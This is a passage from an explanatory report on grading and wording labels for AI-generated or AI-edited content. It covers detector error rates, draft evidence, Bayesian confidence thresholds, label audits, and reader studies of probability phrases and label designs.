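The EU code of practice treats forensic detection as not yet mature enough to meet the legal requirements, so providers can't use it in place of marks. Article 50 requires technical solutions that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. Forensic detection has trouble meeting several of these criteria because humanizers defeat it, its results on edited text are often wrong, and two leading detectors can classify the same article in opposite ways. It also rarely gives the provider or the public anything they can check.

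Detector makers can fairly reply that their best products now rarely flag work by people who used no AI. Vendors advertise false positive rates below 1 percent, and the results from the admissions essays support that claim for the "AI" label. Thai and colleagues also argue that a graded score would reduce false accusations, because a teacher who allows proofreading could set the threshold above the scores that proofread work receives. But they acknowledge that their own detector makes errors that could harm people.

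The reply is convincing for long texts that are either all human or all AI. It is much weaker for mixed work, because a threshold that allows proofreading must still separate heavy editing from generation. An editor can reasonably use a detector to decide which articles to ask about, but should base the grade on better evidence.

### Drafts, version histories and writing logs

The alternative is evidence of how the work came about. For text it takes three main forms:

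| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss | Cost to privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved drafts | The text at a few points in time | Everything that happened in between | Low, since the author chooses which drafts to share |
| Version history, which many online editors save automatically | The order and size of changes, including long passages that appear all at once | Where a pasted passage came from | Higher, because it includes deleted passages and working hours |
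| Writing log of every keystroke and paste | Pauses, false starts and revisions | Whether the author was copying from another screen | Highest, because it also records how the person types |

A draft can settle whether content is "AI-altered" or "jointly made" when a detector cannot. A genuine, dated draft from before AI changed the content is enough to choose "AI-altered" if it has a beginning, a middle and an end.

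Authors can fake evidence that they wrote a text themselves. They can retype a chatbot's answer by hand, ask AI for a rough "early draft", or change a computer's clock before saving a file. Several kinds of evidence that agree are therefore more convincing than one. In the Caine Prize case, a forger would have had to make the file metadata, the interviews and the magazine's documents all agree.

Missing drafts are weak evidence of AI use, because some people write on paper, dictate, or save over the same file. A school or newspaper that may want drafts should ask people to keep them when it assigns the work, since nobody can produce a genuine draft afterwards.

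Full logs can also expose information unrelated to AI. A reporter's deleted notes may name a confidential source, and a pupil's log shows when they were at their desk at home. Typing patterns may reveal a disability. An editor can limit this exposure by letting the author keep the log and show only the relevant part, and by storing the finding rather than the log.

In the invented newspaper case, a detector result of "AI-edited" would add almost nothing, since the contributor has already said that AI "polished" the article. To check that claim, the opinion editor needs only the last version from before the contributor used AI and the version that AI returned. The contributor could keep earlier drafts and notes private.

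## Turning the evidence into a grade, and revising it

By this point a labeller may have a signed record, a watermark result, the maker's own account and a detector's score for the same item. The labeller must then decide how much weight to give each, and how sure to be before publishing a grade.

### The order of checks

*Media Integrity and Authentication*, by a Microsoft team, examines what a checker might find on media that started with a signed record, a watermark and a *fingerprint*. A fingerprint is a code that software computes from the content and stores in a database, and it can still match a slightly altered copy. Attacks and errors can produce 60 sets of results, and only 20 justify high confidence. In those 20, either the file has a valid signed record that matches it, or its watermark leads to a stored record that matches it.

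The team therefore reads the record first and stops if it is valid. Otherwise it tries the watermark and then the fingerprint. It uses AI detectors as "a last resort" for media that none of these methods catch, and as the main defence against misuse of open-source generators.

That order suits someone who wants to know whether a file is intact. A labeller who has to grade AI's contribution often can't stop at a valid record, which may show only that AI changed something. The Microsoft procedure also has no step for asking the maker. For a graded label, the order becomes:

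1. Validate the signed record and follow it back to the first version. If the file has no record, search for a stored copy.
2. Query the watermark detectors of the providers whose systems the maker most likely used.
3. Ask the maker what AI did, and request the last version from before AI and the version it returned.
4. Run a forensic detector only if its result could settle a remaining question, and only if someone has measured its errors on similar content.
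5. Choose the narrowest contribution grade or range that fits, then the certainty grade. List the evidence, including checks that found nothing.

The editor questions the maker before consulting the detector because questions can produce new evidence. Schnell (2026) points out in *Who Wrote This?* that a detector has only the words already on the page, whereas a questioner can base each question on the last answer. An editor can ask where a figure came from or why the author picked one example over another. Honest people sometimes answer such questions badly, especially under pressure, and an editor who has already seen a high AI score may mistake nerves for guilt.

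A platform with millions of uploads can't question every uploader, so it may have to run detectors first to decide whom to ask. Running a detector first doesn't make its result stronger evidence.

In *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in Art Authentication*, Popovici, Tarsis and colleagues propose a similar rule that expert judgement, provenance research or scientific analysis should corroborate even a high AI score. A company that sells AI authentication co-wrote the framework, which makes its caution more persuasive.

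### From a flag to a probability

*Bayes' rule* shows how far a piece of evidence should move a labeller's estimate. It is simplest in odds, which are the probability that AI was involved divided by the probability that it wasn't:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds before the evidence come from the base rate. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if AI was involved than if it wasn't. For a detector's flag, it is the detection rate divided by the false positive rate. All the figures in this table are illustrative:

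| Evidence | Odds before | Likelihood ratio | Odds after | Probability of AI involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flag, with a base rate of 30%, 80% detection and 1% false positives | 30/70 = 0.43 | 80/1 = 80 | 34.3 | 97% |
| A flag, with a base rate of 5%, 80% detection and 5% false positives | 5/95 = 0.053 | 80/5 = 16 | 0.84 | 46% |
| No watermark found, with a base rate of 30% | 30/70 = 0.43 | 64/100 = 0.64 | 0.27 | 22% |

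In the second row, 50 of every 1,000 texts involve AI, and the detector flags 40 of those 50. It also flags about 48 of the 950 human texts, so fewer than half of its flags are correct.

The third row covers the case where 40 percent of AI texts carry a readable mark and the detector finds 90 percent of those marks, so it finds a mark in 36 percent of AI texts. It finds nothing in the other 64 percent and in practically all human texts, so finding no mark only lowers the estimated probability that AI wrote the text from 30 to about 22 percent.

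The answer is only as good as the base rate and error rates used to calculate it. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that about 24 percent of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share was 11.6 percent on the best-connected sites and 27.5 percent on the least connected. Among American newspapers in the summer of 2025, Russell and colleagues found AI flags on 1.7 percent of articles at papers with a circulation above 100,000, and on 9.3 percent at smaller ones. A labeller should take the base rate from the narrowest pool that has a trustworthy figure.

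False positive rates can shift even more. Visokay and colleagues set a free version of the detector Pangram to flag 1 percent of the human texts in a benchmark. On web pages from before 2022, it wrongly flagged 4.5 percent of the English pages and 28.5 percent of the bilingual ones. With the first row's base rate and detection rate, the chance that a flagged page involved AI would fall from 97 percent to 88 percent for English pages and 55 percent for bilingual ones.

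For some languages, the available detectors are no use. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested popular free detectors on Kazakh. One flagged 81.4 percent of the human passages as AI and tended to give human text higher AI scores than machine text. Detectors trained on Kazakh for the study could rank texts well, but a school that has only the free ones should leave them out of the calculation.

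### Evidence that overlaps

Suppose a second detector, whose flags also have a likelihood ratio of 80, flags the text in the first row. Multiplying the odds by 80 again gives a 99.96 percent probability that AI wrote the text, or about a 1 in 2,700 chance that a human did. This is correct only if the detectors make their mistakes independently.

If they don't, the labeller needs the likelihood ratio of the second flag *given the first*. Suppose the second detector repeats half of the first one's wrong flags and 95 percent of its right ones. Its flag then multiplies the odds by 95/50, or 1.9, which leaves about a one in 66 chance that the text is human.

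Schnell's account of the 2023 Stanford test on non-native writers shows that detectors' errors can be far from independent. Seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3 percent of 91 human essays as AI-written. If their errors had been independent, all seven would have flagged the same essay in about three cases at most, but they did so in 18. Those detectors are out of date, but several of them relied on how predictable the wording was, and other detectors that do the same could also share errors.

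Detectors that work differently can provide more independent evidence. Visokay and colleagues compared the free Pangram model, which learned from labelled examples, with Binoculars, which relies on how predictable the text is. On 1.77 million English pages from before 2022, the two detectors flagged the same 5,278 pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their flags were independent. For pages like these, a labeller can reasonably multiply the evidence from the two flags.

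Their misses overlapped, and those of the free Pangram model and the company's commercial version overlapped more. In one benchmark, the commercial version missed 36 percent of the AI texts that the free one had missed, but only 4 percent of those it had caught. The free one caught 72 percent of the AI texts, so the commercial version missed about 13 percent overall. If 30 percent of texts involve AI, a text that passes both has about a 4 percent chance of AI involvement. Treating their misses as independent would give 1.5 percent. Visokay and colleagues left the commercial version out of their estimates because including it would "count the same evidence twice".

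Other evidence can overlap too. If an image generator writes a signed record and a watermark at the same time, both show that this generator handled the picture, so the watermark adds little to the record. An author's statement and an undated draft both depend on the author's honesty.

### What a maker's word is worth

A declaration has a likelihood ratio, like any other evidence. The ratio is how often people who used AI would make the statement, divided by how often people who didn't would make it. Suppose 90 percent of authors who used AI deny it and 10 percent admit it, while one in a thousand who didn't use it says they did by mistake. A denial then has a ratio of about 0.9 and lowers a base rate of 30 percent to 28 percent. An admission has a ratio of 100 and raises the same base rate to 98 percent. These figures are invented, but an admission is typically much stronger evidence than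 a denial when a maker has something to lose.

A missing disclosure is even weaker evidence against AI use than a denial. Almost none of the flagged newspaper articles that Russell and colleagues checked disclosed AI use, so a disclosure is likely to be missing whether or not AI was involved.

People can also gain by falsely calling content AI-made, as a politician might when caught on a genuine recording. The scheme accepts a declaration of "AI-made" as enough for the grade "supported", but that exception should cover only makers who describe their own work and gain nothing from the claim.

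Many disclosure statements admit some use of AI while defending the author's own contribution. Schnell discloses that a chatbot proposed early structures for his paper and wrote parts of the early drafts, and that he then rewrote most sections. In the proposed scheme, the paper is "jointly made" because he had no complete version before AI began. The certainty grade is "unconfirmed" because the only evidence is his word. Few authors would invent such a disclosure, so it is good evidence that AI did at least this much, but weaker evidence that AI did no more.

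A maker can strengthen a statement about AI use by making it easy to check. An editor can't test "I used AI a little," but an author who names the program and sends its input and output runs a real risk of being contradicted.

### How sure is sure enough

Suppose a wrong label does *k* times as much harm as leaving out a correct one. If the label has a probability *p* of being right, the expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *k* from publishing it and *p* from withholding it. Publishing is better when *p* is above *k*/(*k* + 1).

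Readers are likely to rely more on a firm label than on a hedged one, so a mistake in a firm label does more harm and calls for a higher threshold. These ratios are suggestions for a newspaper:

| Certainty grade | Harm of a wrong label, relative to leaving out a right one | Lowest probability |
|---|---|---|
| Established | 99 times | 99% |
| Supported | 9 times | 90% |
| Unconfirmed | Equal | 50% |
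| Disputed | Not applicable | No grade or useful range reaches 50% |

An item has to pass both the probability threshold and the scheme's own test for the kind of evidence. If a detector's flag implies a 97 percent probability but nothing else supports it, the item stays "unconfirmed". The second test matters because a probability calculated as 97 percent can really be 55 percent if the assumption about the pool is wrong, as the bilingual web pages show.

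A school or a prize should set higher ratios for any label that contradicts the maker, because the maker could lose a degree or a career. It should also keep "unconfirmed" findings of AI use in its files. The Microsoft team similarly recommends that public checking tools consider showing only high-confidence results, and that companies consider giving forensic investigators access to the weaker ones.

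Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, start from the false accusations instead. An organisation chooses a *policy cap*, the highest false positive rate it will accept, then adjusts the detector's threshold to stay within it. In the paper's tests of four detectors on 1,992 human passages and matching AI texts, only Pangram still caught AI text reliably at a cap of 0.5 percent.

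A cap on the false positive rate protects human authors as a group, but it doesn't control what share of flags are wrong. With a 0.5 percent cap and 80 percent detection, about one flag in nine is wrong if AI made 5 percent of the content, and more than one in three if it made 1 percent. An organisation therefore needs both the cap and the probability thresholds.

It also has to decide how to treat a detector's "mixed" result. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) counted "mixed" as "human" to give reviewers the benefit of the doubt under a rule that allowed AI polishing. The detectors still flagged too many permitted reviews. Under a rule against all AI use, they missed violations. Pangram classed 74.7 percent of the AI-polished reviews as "human", and GPTZero 10.5 percent. No treatment of "mixed" makes these detectors suitable for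 enforcing a boundary between correction and rewriting.

The contribution grade "unknown" typically applies to an old file with no metadata and no living maker, a caption too short to test, or a text in a language for which nobody has validated a detector. When the evidence conflicts, the right grade is "disputed", so that readers know somebody found evidence.

### The newspaper case resolved

The opinion editor in the invented case can now label both items. The photograph has a valid signed record that lists an AI edit to one area of the picture. The editor asks the contributor for the original camera file, confirms that it matches the camera's signed record, compares the two pictures, and finds that AI removed a bystander.

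Removing a person is a content change, so the range "AI-corrected or AI-altered" narrows to "AI-altered". The grade is "established" because the record covers the picture from capture to publication and the editor has checked it. The newspaper could instead print the camera file, which would be labeled "no AI content".

The article has no metadata. The contributor names the chatbot, and the chatbot provider's detector finds no watermark, but that is weak evidence about a text that mixes human and AI writing. The contributor then sends the complete last draft written before using AI and the text the chatbot returned. The chatbot reworded 38 of the draft's 62 sentences and added a sentence with an unemployment figure that wasn't in the draft.

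"Polished" therefore understated AI's role, and the grade is "AI-altered". AI may also have written the draft, so the editor phones the contributor and asks how the argument developed and where its main example came from. The answers are consistent with the draft and the file's dates. But all this evidence comes from one person, so the editor goes no higher than "supported". The editor doesn't run a detector because it couldn't distinguish between the remaining possibilities.

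| Item | Contribution grade | Certainty grade | Evidence basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | AI-altered: one bystander removed | Established | Signed record, checked against the camera file |
| Article | AI-altered: 38 sentences reworded, one added | Supported | Declaration with drafts; no watermark found |

One label for the whole page would either overstate the certainty about the article or understate the certainty about the photograph. The editor also has to check the unemployment figure, which matters more to readers than the 38 reworded sentences.

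The result would be different if the contributor had denied using AI and refused to send drafts. Suppose the article was then flagged by a detector that catches 80 percent of articles involving AI and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. At a base rate of 5 percent, close to the share of opinion pieces that Pangram flagged at three national newspapers, the chance of AI involvement would be about 81 percent. That is too low for "supported". The newspaper could reasonably decline to publish the piece without drafts, but it should not print an accusation.

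### Revising a label

Museums expect attributions to change. When a curator rejects a famous name, the museum often keeps it in the record as "formerly attributed to", so that someone who knows the picture from an old catalogue can still find it and see that the attribution has changed. The record should also keep the old reasoning, because a rejected attribution may later be restored, as happened with about 70 paintings reattributed to Rembrandt in 2014.

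An AI label needs the same kind of history. Each version should carry a date and the name of the person who decided. Its file should record the evidence, the reasons, the assumed base rate, and the name and version of any detector. Popovici and colleagues ask for similar records for updates to their own guidelines, with dated, archived versions and a log that explains each change. If the newspaper later regrades the article, the public label could read "AI-made; formerly labelled AI-altered", with both dates.

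Labels are usually reopened because of new evidence. A stored copy of a signed record may turn up, or a provider may give the labeller access to a detector that was previously unavailable. The EU code requires a company that replaces its detector to make sure the new one can still read earlier marks, which helps with old content. A new detector score is enough reason to review the evidence, but it shouldn't automatically replace a grade based on drafts.

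In the code, Bontcheva and colleagues also encourage companies that publish AI content to offer a channel for reporting missing or incorrect labels. Signatories must review any substantiated report and remedy breaches of Article 50 "without undue delay". But Article 50 requires labels on AI content and doesn't forbid them on human work. So a writer whose own article carries a false AI label can get it reviewed under the code, but the signatory may not have to correct it.

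A labelling scheme should close that gap with its own appeal process. The maker should see all the evidence, including the exact text that a detector tested, and someone other than the original labeller should decide the appeal. While the appeal is open, the label should show that it is under review. However, if the label rests only on a detector, the organisation should remove it until the appeal is decided, since the Caine Prize review shows that a careful answer can take a month.

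Correcting copies is harder, and a newspaper cannot recall printed pages. The EU code asks companies to embed the visible label in the content or make it appear embedded, and encourages them to work with distributors to preserve it. This helps keep the label on copies, even when the label is wrong. A newspaper can reduce the problem by embedding only a short mark with a link to the current record, where it can change the grade for every reader who follows the link. It should also notify the outlets that republished the item. For pictures, a watermark that leads to a stored record could bring up the correction even from a screenshot, if the newspaper has updated the record.

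### Auditing the scheme

An audit has to find out whether labellers agree with one another and whether they are right.

Raw agreement exaggerates the first, because two people who guess will sometimes agree. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In Russell and colleagues' comparison of two detectors, for example, Pangram had classed half of the 1,000 articles as AI and half as human, and GPTZero classed 882 of them the same way. Because Pangram's classes were evenly split, chance alone would produce agreement on half of the articles, whatever share GPTZero classed as AI. Kappa is therefore (0.882 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.764, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

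The same study had two people sort articles into 19 topics. They agreed on 87 percent, slightly less often than the detectors, but their kappa was 0.85 because two people rarely agree by chance when there are 19 topics.

Kappa matters most when one grade dominates. Suppose two editors each grade 100 retouched photographs, and each calls 90 "AI-corrected" and 10 "AI-altered". They agree on 90 photographs, but they would agree on about 82 by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82), so kappa is only 0.44. They agree on only five "AI-altered" photographs, and that is the grade where the label matters. The scheme's definition of a correction would need more examples.

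Two labellers can also agree and both be wrong, so the audit has to measure *calibration*, which is how often labels with a given certainty grade prove right. If the threshold for "supported" is 90 percent, at least nine in ten such labels should prove right on a deeper check. The auditor draws a random sample of them and asks the makers for every surviving draft and log. The auditor can also add test items whose history is fully documented, without telling the labellers. Appeals are a poor substitute for a random sample because makers appeal mainly against labels that hurt them, so appeals mostly miss errors in the makers' favour, such as a false "no AI content" label.

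The sample has to be fairly large to show whether the scheme is meeting its threshold. If 43 of 50 "supported" labels prove right, the rate is 86 percent with a margin of error of about 10 points, which is too wide to tell. If 344 of 400 prove right, the rate is the same but the margin is about 3 points, and the scheme is falling short.

An organisation with an archive can easily measure its detector's false positive rate by testing articles it published before ChatGPT. If a newspaper runs 3,000 old opinion pieces through the detector and gets no flags, the rate on that kind of writing is probably below 0.1 percent. Today's human writing may differ from the archive, so the estimate will slowly go out of date.

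Jabarian and Imas want such audits to be routine and public, like stress tests for banks, so that organisations can reset their thresholds as AI models and detectors change. When an audit shows that "supported" labels are less reliable than they should be, the organisation should tighten the test for new items and reopen old labels based on the same kind of evidence, which it can find only if it recorded the evidence for each label.

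## Wording that readers understand as intended

An audit may show that nine in ten labels graded "supported" are right, but readers see only the word, which some may take to mean "proved" and others "possible". Psychologists have long studied the same problem with words such as "likely", and their results can guide the wording of certainty grades. Contribution grades have a separate problem, because readers have their own ideas of what "AI-generated" means.

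### What readers take "likely" to mean

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, attaches a fixed probability range to each of seven phrases. "Very likely", for example, means a probability above 90 percent. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understand the phrases that way. They showed 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers moved a slider to the probability they thought the panel meant, and then to the lowest and highest probabilities that would fit.

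One group saw only the sentences, and another could also open the panel's table of definitions. Two more groups saw a range of numbers printed beside each phrase. The table compares the median answers of the first two groups with those of the last two:

| Phrase | What the panel means | Median answer, no numbers in the sentence | Median answer, range beside the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
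| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the terms appeared without numbers, the volunteers' median answer was the same for "unlikely" and "very unlikely", so a scale that relies on "very" to separate two grades may fail. Answers also varied widely. A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70 percent. Printing the range helped, but 41 percent of answers still fell outside the panel's definitions, down from 53 percent.

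*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a much larger survey, with almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, people took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50 percent than the panel intended. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, most participants put one "very likely" statement, about heat waves and heavy rain, at around 70 percent. Printing the ranges doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme phrases. It also brought readings in different languages closer together, which is useful for anyone translating a label.

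Even with the ranges in front of them, only about 40 percent of people gave answers that matched the definitions. Budescu told the news site SciDev.Net (Verma, Howgego and Padma) that some respondents may have let their own beliefs about the climate influence their estimates. Similarly, someone who already thinks a video is fake may read the label "possibly AI-generated" as confirmation.

People also differ in what they take probability words to mean. One reader may always take "likely" to mean at least 50 percent and another at least 75 percent, as the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* explains. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* finds that the literature unanimously criticises using such words without numbers.

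### Where to print the number

Many organisations define their terms in a glossary and expect readers to look there. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested how well that works. They gave 924 people, about half of them in Australia, eight sentences from American intelligence reports. The US intelligence community has a scale of seven phrases with ranges that don't overlap. "Very unlikely", for instance, means 5 to 20 percent.

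Participants gave a lowest, best and highest estimate for each sentence, and the researchers measured how far each person's range overlapped with the official one. For example, if someone reads "very unlikely" as 1 to 15 percent and the official range is 5 to 20 percent, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, an overlap of 53 percent.

| Where the reader could find the official range | Average overlap | Best estimates inside the official range |
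|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 32% | 59% |
| In a table that opened with a click | 39% | 64% |
| In a small box that appeared under the mouse pointer | 40% | 65% |
| In brackets beside the phrase | 66% | 82% |

Only about half of the people given a link or a pop-up box used it, although the researchers had added instructions about the box. Overlap was still only 44 percent for those who used the linked table and 49 percent for those who used the box. A labeller should therefore print the meaning of a certainty grade next to the grade. Art buyers who never open an auction house's glossary have the same problem as the readers who skipped the link or box, and glossaries can also conflict between houses.

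Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which people came closer to the intended meaning of "likely" when they saw "66–100%" than when they saw "> 66%". Most of the benefit may come from the number. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports an experiment with 1,202 people in which numbers alone and words with numbers both led to better agreement than words alone. An earlier version of the paper also reports that the combination did no better than numbers alone. Budescu still recommends the combination because some readers prefer words and others prefer numbers.

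The certainty grade "supported", proposed earlier, is easy to express as a percentage range, so a label can read "supported (90–100% sure)". "Unconfirmed" can cover anything from 50 percent upwards, so readers would learn very little from "50–100%" printed beside it. Giving the reason is more useful, such as "we have only the author's word for this".

A number can also suggest more precision than the labeller has. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that added figures to its phrases from 2004 to 2011, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Its analysts resisted at first, partly because readers might think the figures had been calculated scientifically, but they got used to the practice. Until a newspaper audits its labels, a figure such as "90–100% sure" is only a target. After an audit, the newspaper can base the figure on how often such labels have proved right, which better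 answers the analysts' worry.

Budescu and colleagues advise authors to define an event precisely before stating its probability, because otherwise readers may disagree about both. If a label says "AI was probably used in this article", readers have to guess what "used" means as well as how probable it is, and replacing "probably" with a number would clarify only the probability. "AI probably wrote the second paragraph" describes the event precisely, so only the probability is unclear.

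### When weak support sounds like a denial

Forensic scientists often report how strongly a finding supports one explanation over another, using a scale of phrases tied to likelihood ratios. On a scale that British forensic providers published in 2009, "weak" or "limited" support means a ratio between 1 and 10, and "extremely strong" support means a ratio above a million. Even weak support should raise a juror's estimate of guilt a little.

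In a 2013 study, Kristy Martire and colleagues gave participants a summary of a theft trial with expert evidence of varying strength. Those who read that the evidence weakly supported guilt tended to become *less* convinced that the defendant was guilty, mainly when the expert used words instead of numbers. One explanation is that people expect a prosecution expert to bring strong evidence, so they take weak wording as a sign that the case is poor.

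Research on other phrases also suggests that wording can make readers more or less favorable toward something, even when the probability it conveys is the same. In an experiment that Wintle and colleagues cite, almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when told there was "some possibility" that it would help as when told its effectiveness was "quite uncertain". A separate group had assigned the two phrases the same probability.

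The same could happen if a labeller writes "weak evidence of AI use" to mean that a detector has flagged a text and nothing else supports the flag. Readers may conclude that the text has been cleared, even though a flag from a mediocre detector raised the probability of AI involvement from 5 to 46 percent in the earlier illustration. An editor's internal note should give both figures so that colleagues don't think the flag lowered the probability.

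Readers interpret negative phrases less consistently than positive ones. In the study by Wintle and colleagues, best estimates for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" varied much more from person to person (standard deviation of about 21 percentage points) than those for "likely" and "very likely" (about 13). "Likely written without AI" is therefore probably safer wording than "unlikely to involve AI".

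### "May be", "suspected" and "likely" on AI labels

Chinese platforms must tell users that some content "may be" AI-generated and that other content is "suspected" of being AI-generated. The studies of climate and intelligence reports did not test either phrase or any AI label, so applying their findings to hedged AI labels is an inference.

These labels probably have the same problem as "likely", perhaps to a greater degree. "May be" sets no minimum probability, so it is true of almost any picture on the internet. "Suspected" might suggest wrongdoing, although using AI is usually legal.

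A platform can avoid much of this by naming the evidence behind a label. Kusters and colleagues note in their review of platform practice that TikTok labels some content "AI-generated" and other content "creator labeled as AI-generated". The second wording shows who made the claim, so a viewer can judge how far to trust it. A label based on a detector's finding could be equally direct, such as "Our software flagged this video as AI-made. No one has checked the result."

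Platforms could test such wordings cheaply. They could show the same video to random groups of users, with each group seeing a different label: "may be AI-generated", "suspected of being AI-generated", "likely AI-generated (66–90%)" or a plain statement of the evidence. Each user would estimate the probability that AI made the video. The best label is the one whose readers give estimates that are closest to the platform's own and vary the least.

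### What readers take "AI-generated" to mean

Several wordings seem to work for a label that only has to signal AI involvement. Kusters and colleagues cite a study by Epstein and colleagues in which people consistently associated "AI-generated", "Generated with an AI tool" and "AI manipulated" with AI. But none of these phrases describes what a person did.

Many readers seem to assume that content labelled "AI-generated" was made without any human involvement. Altay and Gilardi (2024) put this label on headlines, including some that people had written, and found that readers became more sceptical because they assumed full automation. The Dutch research programme AlgoSoc concludes that a generic "AI-generated" label can cause misunderstandings about how content was made, and that labels should reflect degrees of AI involvement.

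Labels can also confuse readers because some explain how content was made and others warn that it could do harm. "AI manipulated" can be read either way, because "manipulated" can mean "edited" or "made to deceive". If a platform wants to do both, it should use two sentences, such as "AI replaced the face in this video" and "The person shown did not say these words". The second sentence would be just as important if an actor had imitated the person's voice without AI.

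In a technical background paper, AlgoSoc warns that users may assume unlabelled content is human-made. A website that labels only some of its articles should therefore tell readers what a missing label means.

### Four ways to show who did what

Most AI labels are short phrases or icons. Kusters and colleagues wanted to know whether other forms could better show how people and AI had shared the work on a news article. Ten designers and specialists in human-computer interaction came up with 69 ideas, and the researchers turned four of them into working prototypes:

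| Form | What the reader sees | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Sentences naming the AI model and what it and the journalist did | Short and familiar | Worst at showing the steps, and one reader compared it to a legal disclaimer |
| Role-based timeline | A row of person and robot icons with captions | Clear and easy to understand | Made AI's part seem larger in mostly human articles |
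| Task-based timeline | Five stages of news production, with a symbol where AI took part and details under the mouse pointer | Good overview, and most often the readers' first choice | Nine readers overlooked the details |
| Chatbot | A menu of ready-made questions and answers | Most in-depth information | Hardest to understand and slowest to use |

They then tested the prototypes on 32 people aged 22 to 72. The test used two BBC articles on low-stakes subjects, each in two versions. For the mostly human version, ChatGPT wrote a new headline and slightly adjusted the journalist's text. For the mostly AI version, it wrote a 400-word article from the headline alone.

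Every participant saw each of the four versions with each of the four forms, over 16 rounds. In each round, they read the article without a label. The label then appeared underneath, and they answered questions about how much of the work AI had done and which tasks it had performed. The researchers also tracked participants' eyes, but only 20 people's recordings were usable.

Participants could usually tell the mostly human articles from the mostly AI ones with all four forms of the label. But the form affected their answers, even with the same facts behind the label. When a mostly human article had the role-based timeline, the odds of an answer closer to "AI" were about 3.5 to 5 times as high as with the other forms. The sample was small, so the true effect could range from almost nothing to more than tenfold. The timeline also led people to credit AI with more of the fact-checking in both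 kinds of article.

One participant suggested that this happens because the icons give the impression that the roles are split "half half", which only the captions correct. A robot icon that stands for a headline takes up as much space as a person icon that stands for the whole article. Icons should give roughly the right idea of the split even to someone who looks at nothing else.

The task-based timeline seemed to have the opposite effect, making people see more human involvement in articles made mostly by AI than the text or the chatbot did. This finding is less certain because the differences were reported as statistically significant, yet the reported margins of error include the possibility of no difference.

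The study's design may also have hidden some differences. Each participant saw the same version of an article four times, so they could remember what they had learned from an earlier label. Real readers see a label once, so its form might influence them more. The chatbot also offered more detail than the other forms, so its high marks for depth partly reflect its content.

Some people never noticed the pop-up details of the task-based timeline, even in a laboratory where they had been asked to evaluate labels, and one participant said that the information should simply be visible. The pop-up ranges in the study by Wintle and colleagues had a similar problem. Phones also have no mouse pointer to hover with. Pop-up details are useful for readers who want them, but the label has to be accurate for readers who never open them.

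Participants disagreed about where a label should go. Fifteen wanted it at the start of the article, mostly because they thought readers should know early, and eleven wanted it at the end, where it wouldn't distract readers. Signatories to the EU code have less choice. For text that needs a label, Bontcheva and colleagues suggest putting it above the text, near the headline or in the opening credits.

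A few participants doubted that the labels were true. One wasn't sure whether to believe a statement that a journalist had written the article. Briefly stating the evidence for a label, such as "the editor compared the drafts", at least gives readers a reason to believe it, whereas better graphics won't settle their doubt.

### What the EU icon tests measured

Before publishing its three icons, the EU tested several designs with users in a number of member states. The tests covered how authentic people thought the content was and whether they noticed, recognised, understood and trusted the icon. According to Bontcheva and colleagues, people noticed all the designs easily, but versions with a text label such as "modified" were significantly clearer and more noticeable. CADE's *EU publishes icons for labelling AI-generated content* reports that recognition also improved.

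This supports adding a word to the letters "AI", and fits the other evidence that readers don't guess missing information correctly. The strength of the support is hard to judge because the code doesn't report how many people took part, how much the word helped, or which questions they answered. According to the code, the findings and method will be published, but they do not seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

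People can find a label clear and still misunderstand it, so when studies of the icon do appear, the most important thing to check is whether they measured understanding or only asked people how clear the icon was. Readers in the study by Kusters and colleagues rated the role-based timeline among the clearest forms, yet it was the one that made them overestimate AI's part in mostly human articles.

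Icons also don't help with audio. The code requires audio deepfakes to begin with a short, plain-language spoken disclaimer, either in the language of the recording or in English. The language of the recording is better, because a listener who understands only Hungarian won't understand an English disclaimer before a Hungarian speech.

### Rewriting a poor label

Suppose the newspaper in the invented case had printed "This content may contain AI" above the contributor's opinion article. The editor knows much more than that from comparing the drafts, and has since checked the unemployment figure that the chatbot added. The label can be improved in four steps:

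| Step | Wording after the step |
|---|---|
| Name the item and what AI did | "AI reworded 38 sentences in this article and added an unemployment figure." |
| Add what the person did, in the right order | "The author wrote a complete draft. AI then reworded 38 of its 62 sentences and added an unemployment figure." |
| Add the certainty and the evidence | The same, plus: "Supported (90–100% sure): we compared the author's draft with the AI version." |
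| Add what readers should not infer | The same, plus: "We have checked the figure. This label does not rate the author's argument." |

The first step replaces "may contain" with facts, because readers could take that phrase to mean almost anything. The second keeps readers from assuming that AI did everything. The third uses a range on the assumption that the newspaper's audits support it.

The last step is to add a sentence to the label explaining that disclosure is meant to inform people about AI's role, not about whether the content is trustworthy. Bontcheva and colleagues set out this limit in the code, but many readers won't know it. We don't yet know whether such a sentence corrects the misunderstanding, so an editor should keep it short and test it.

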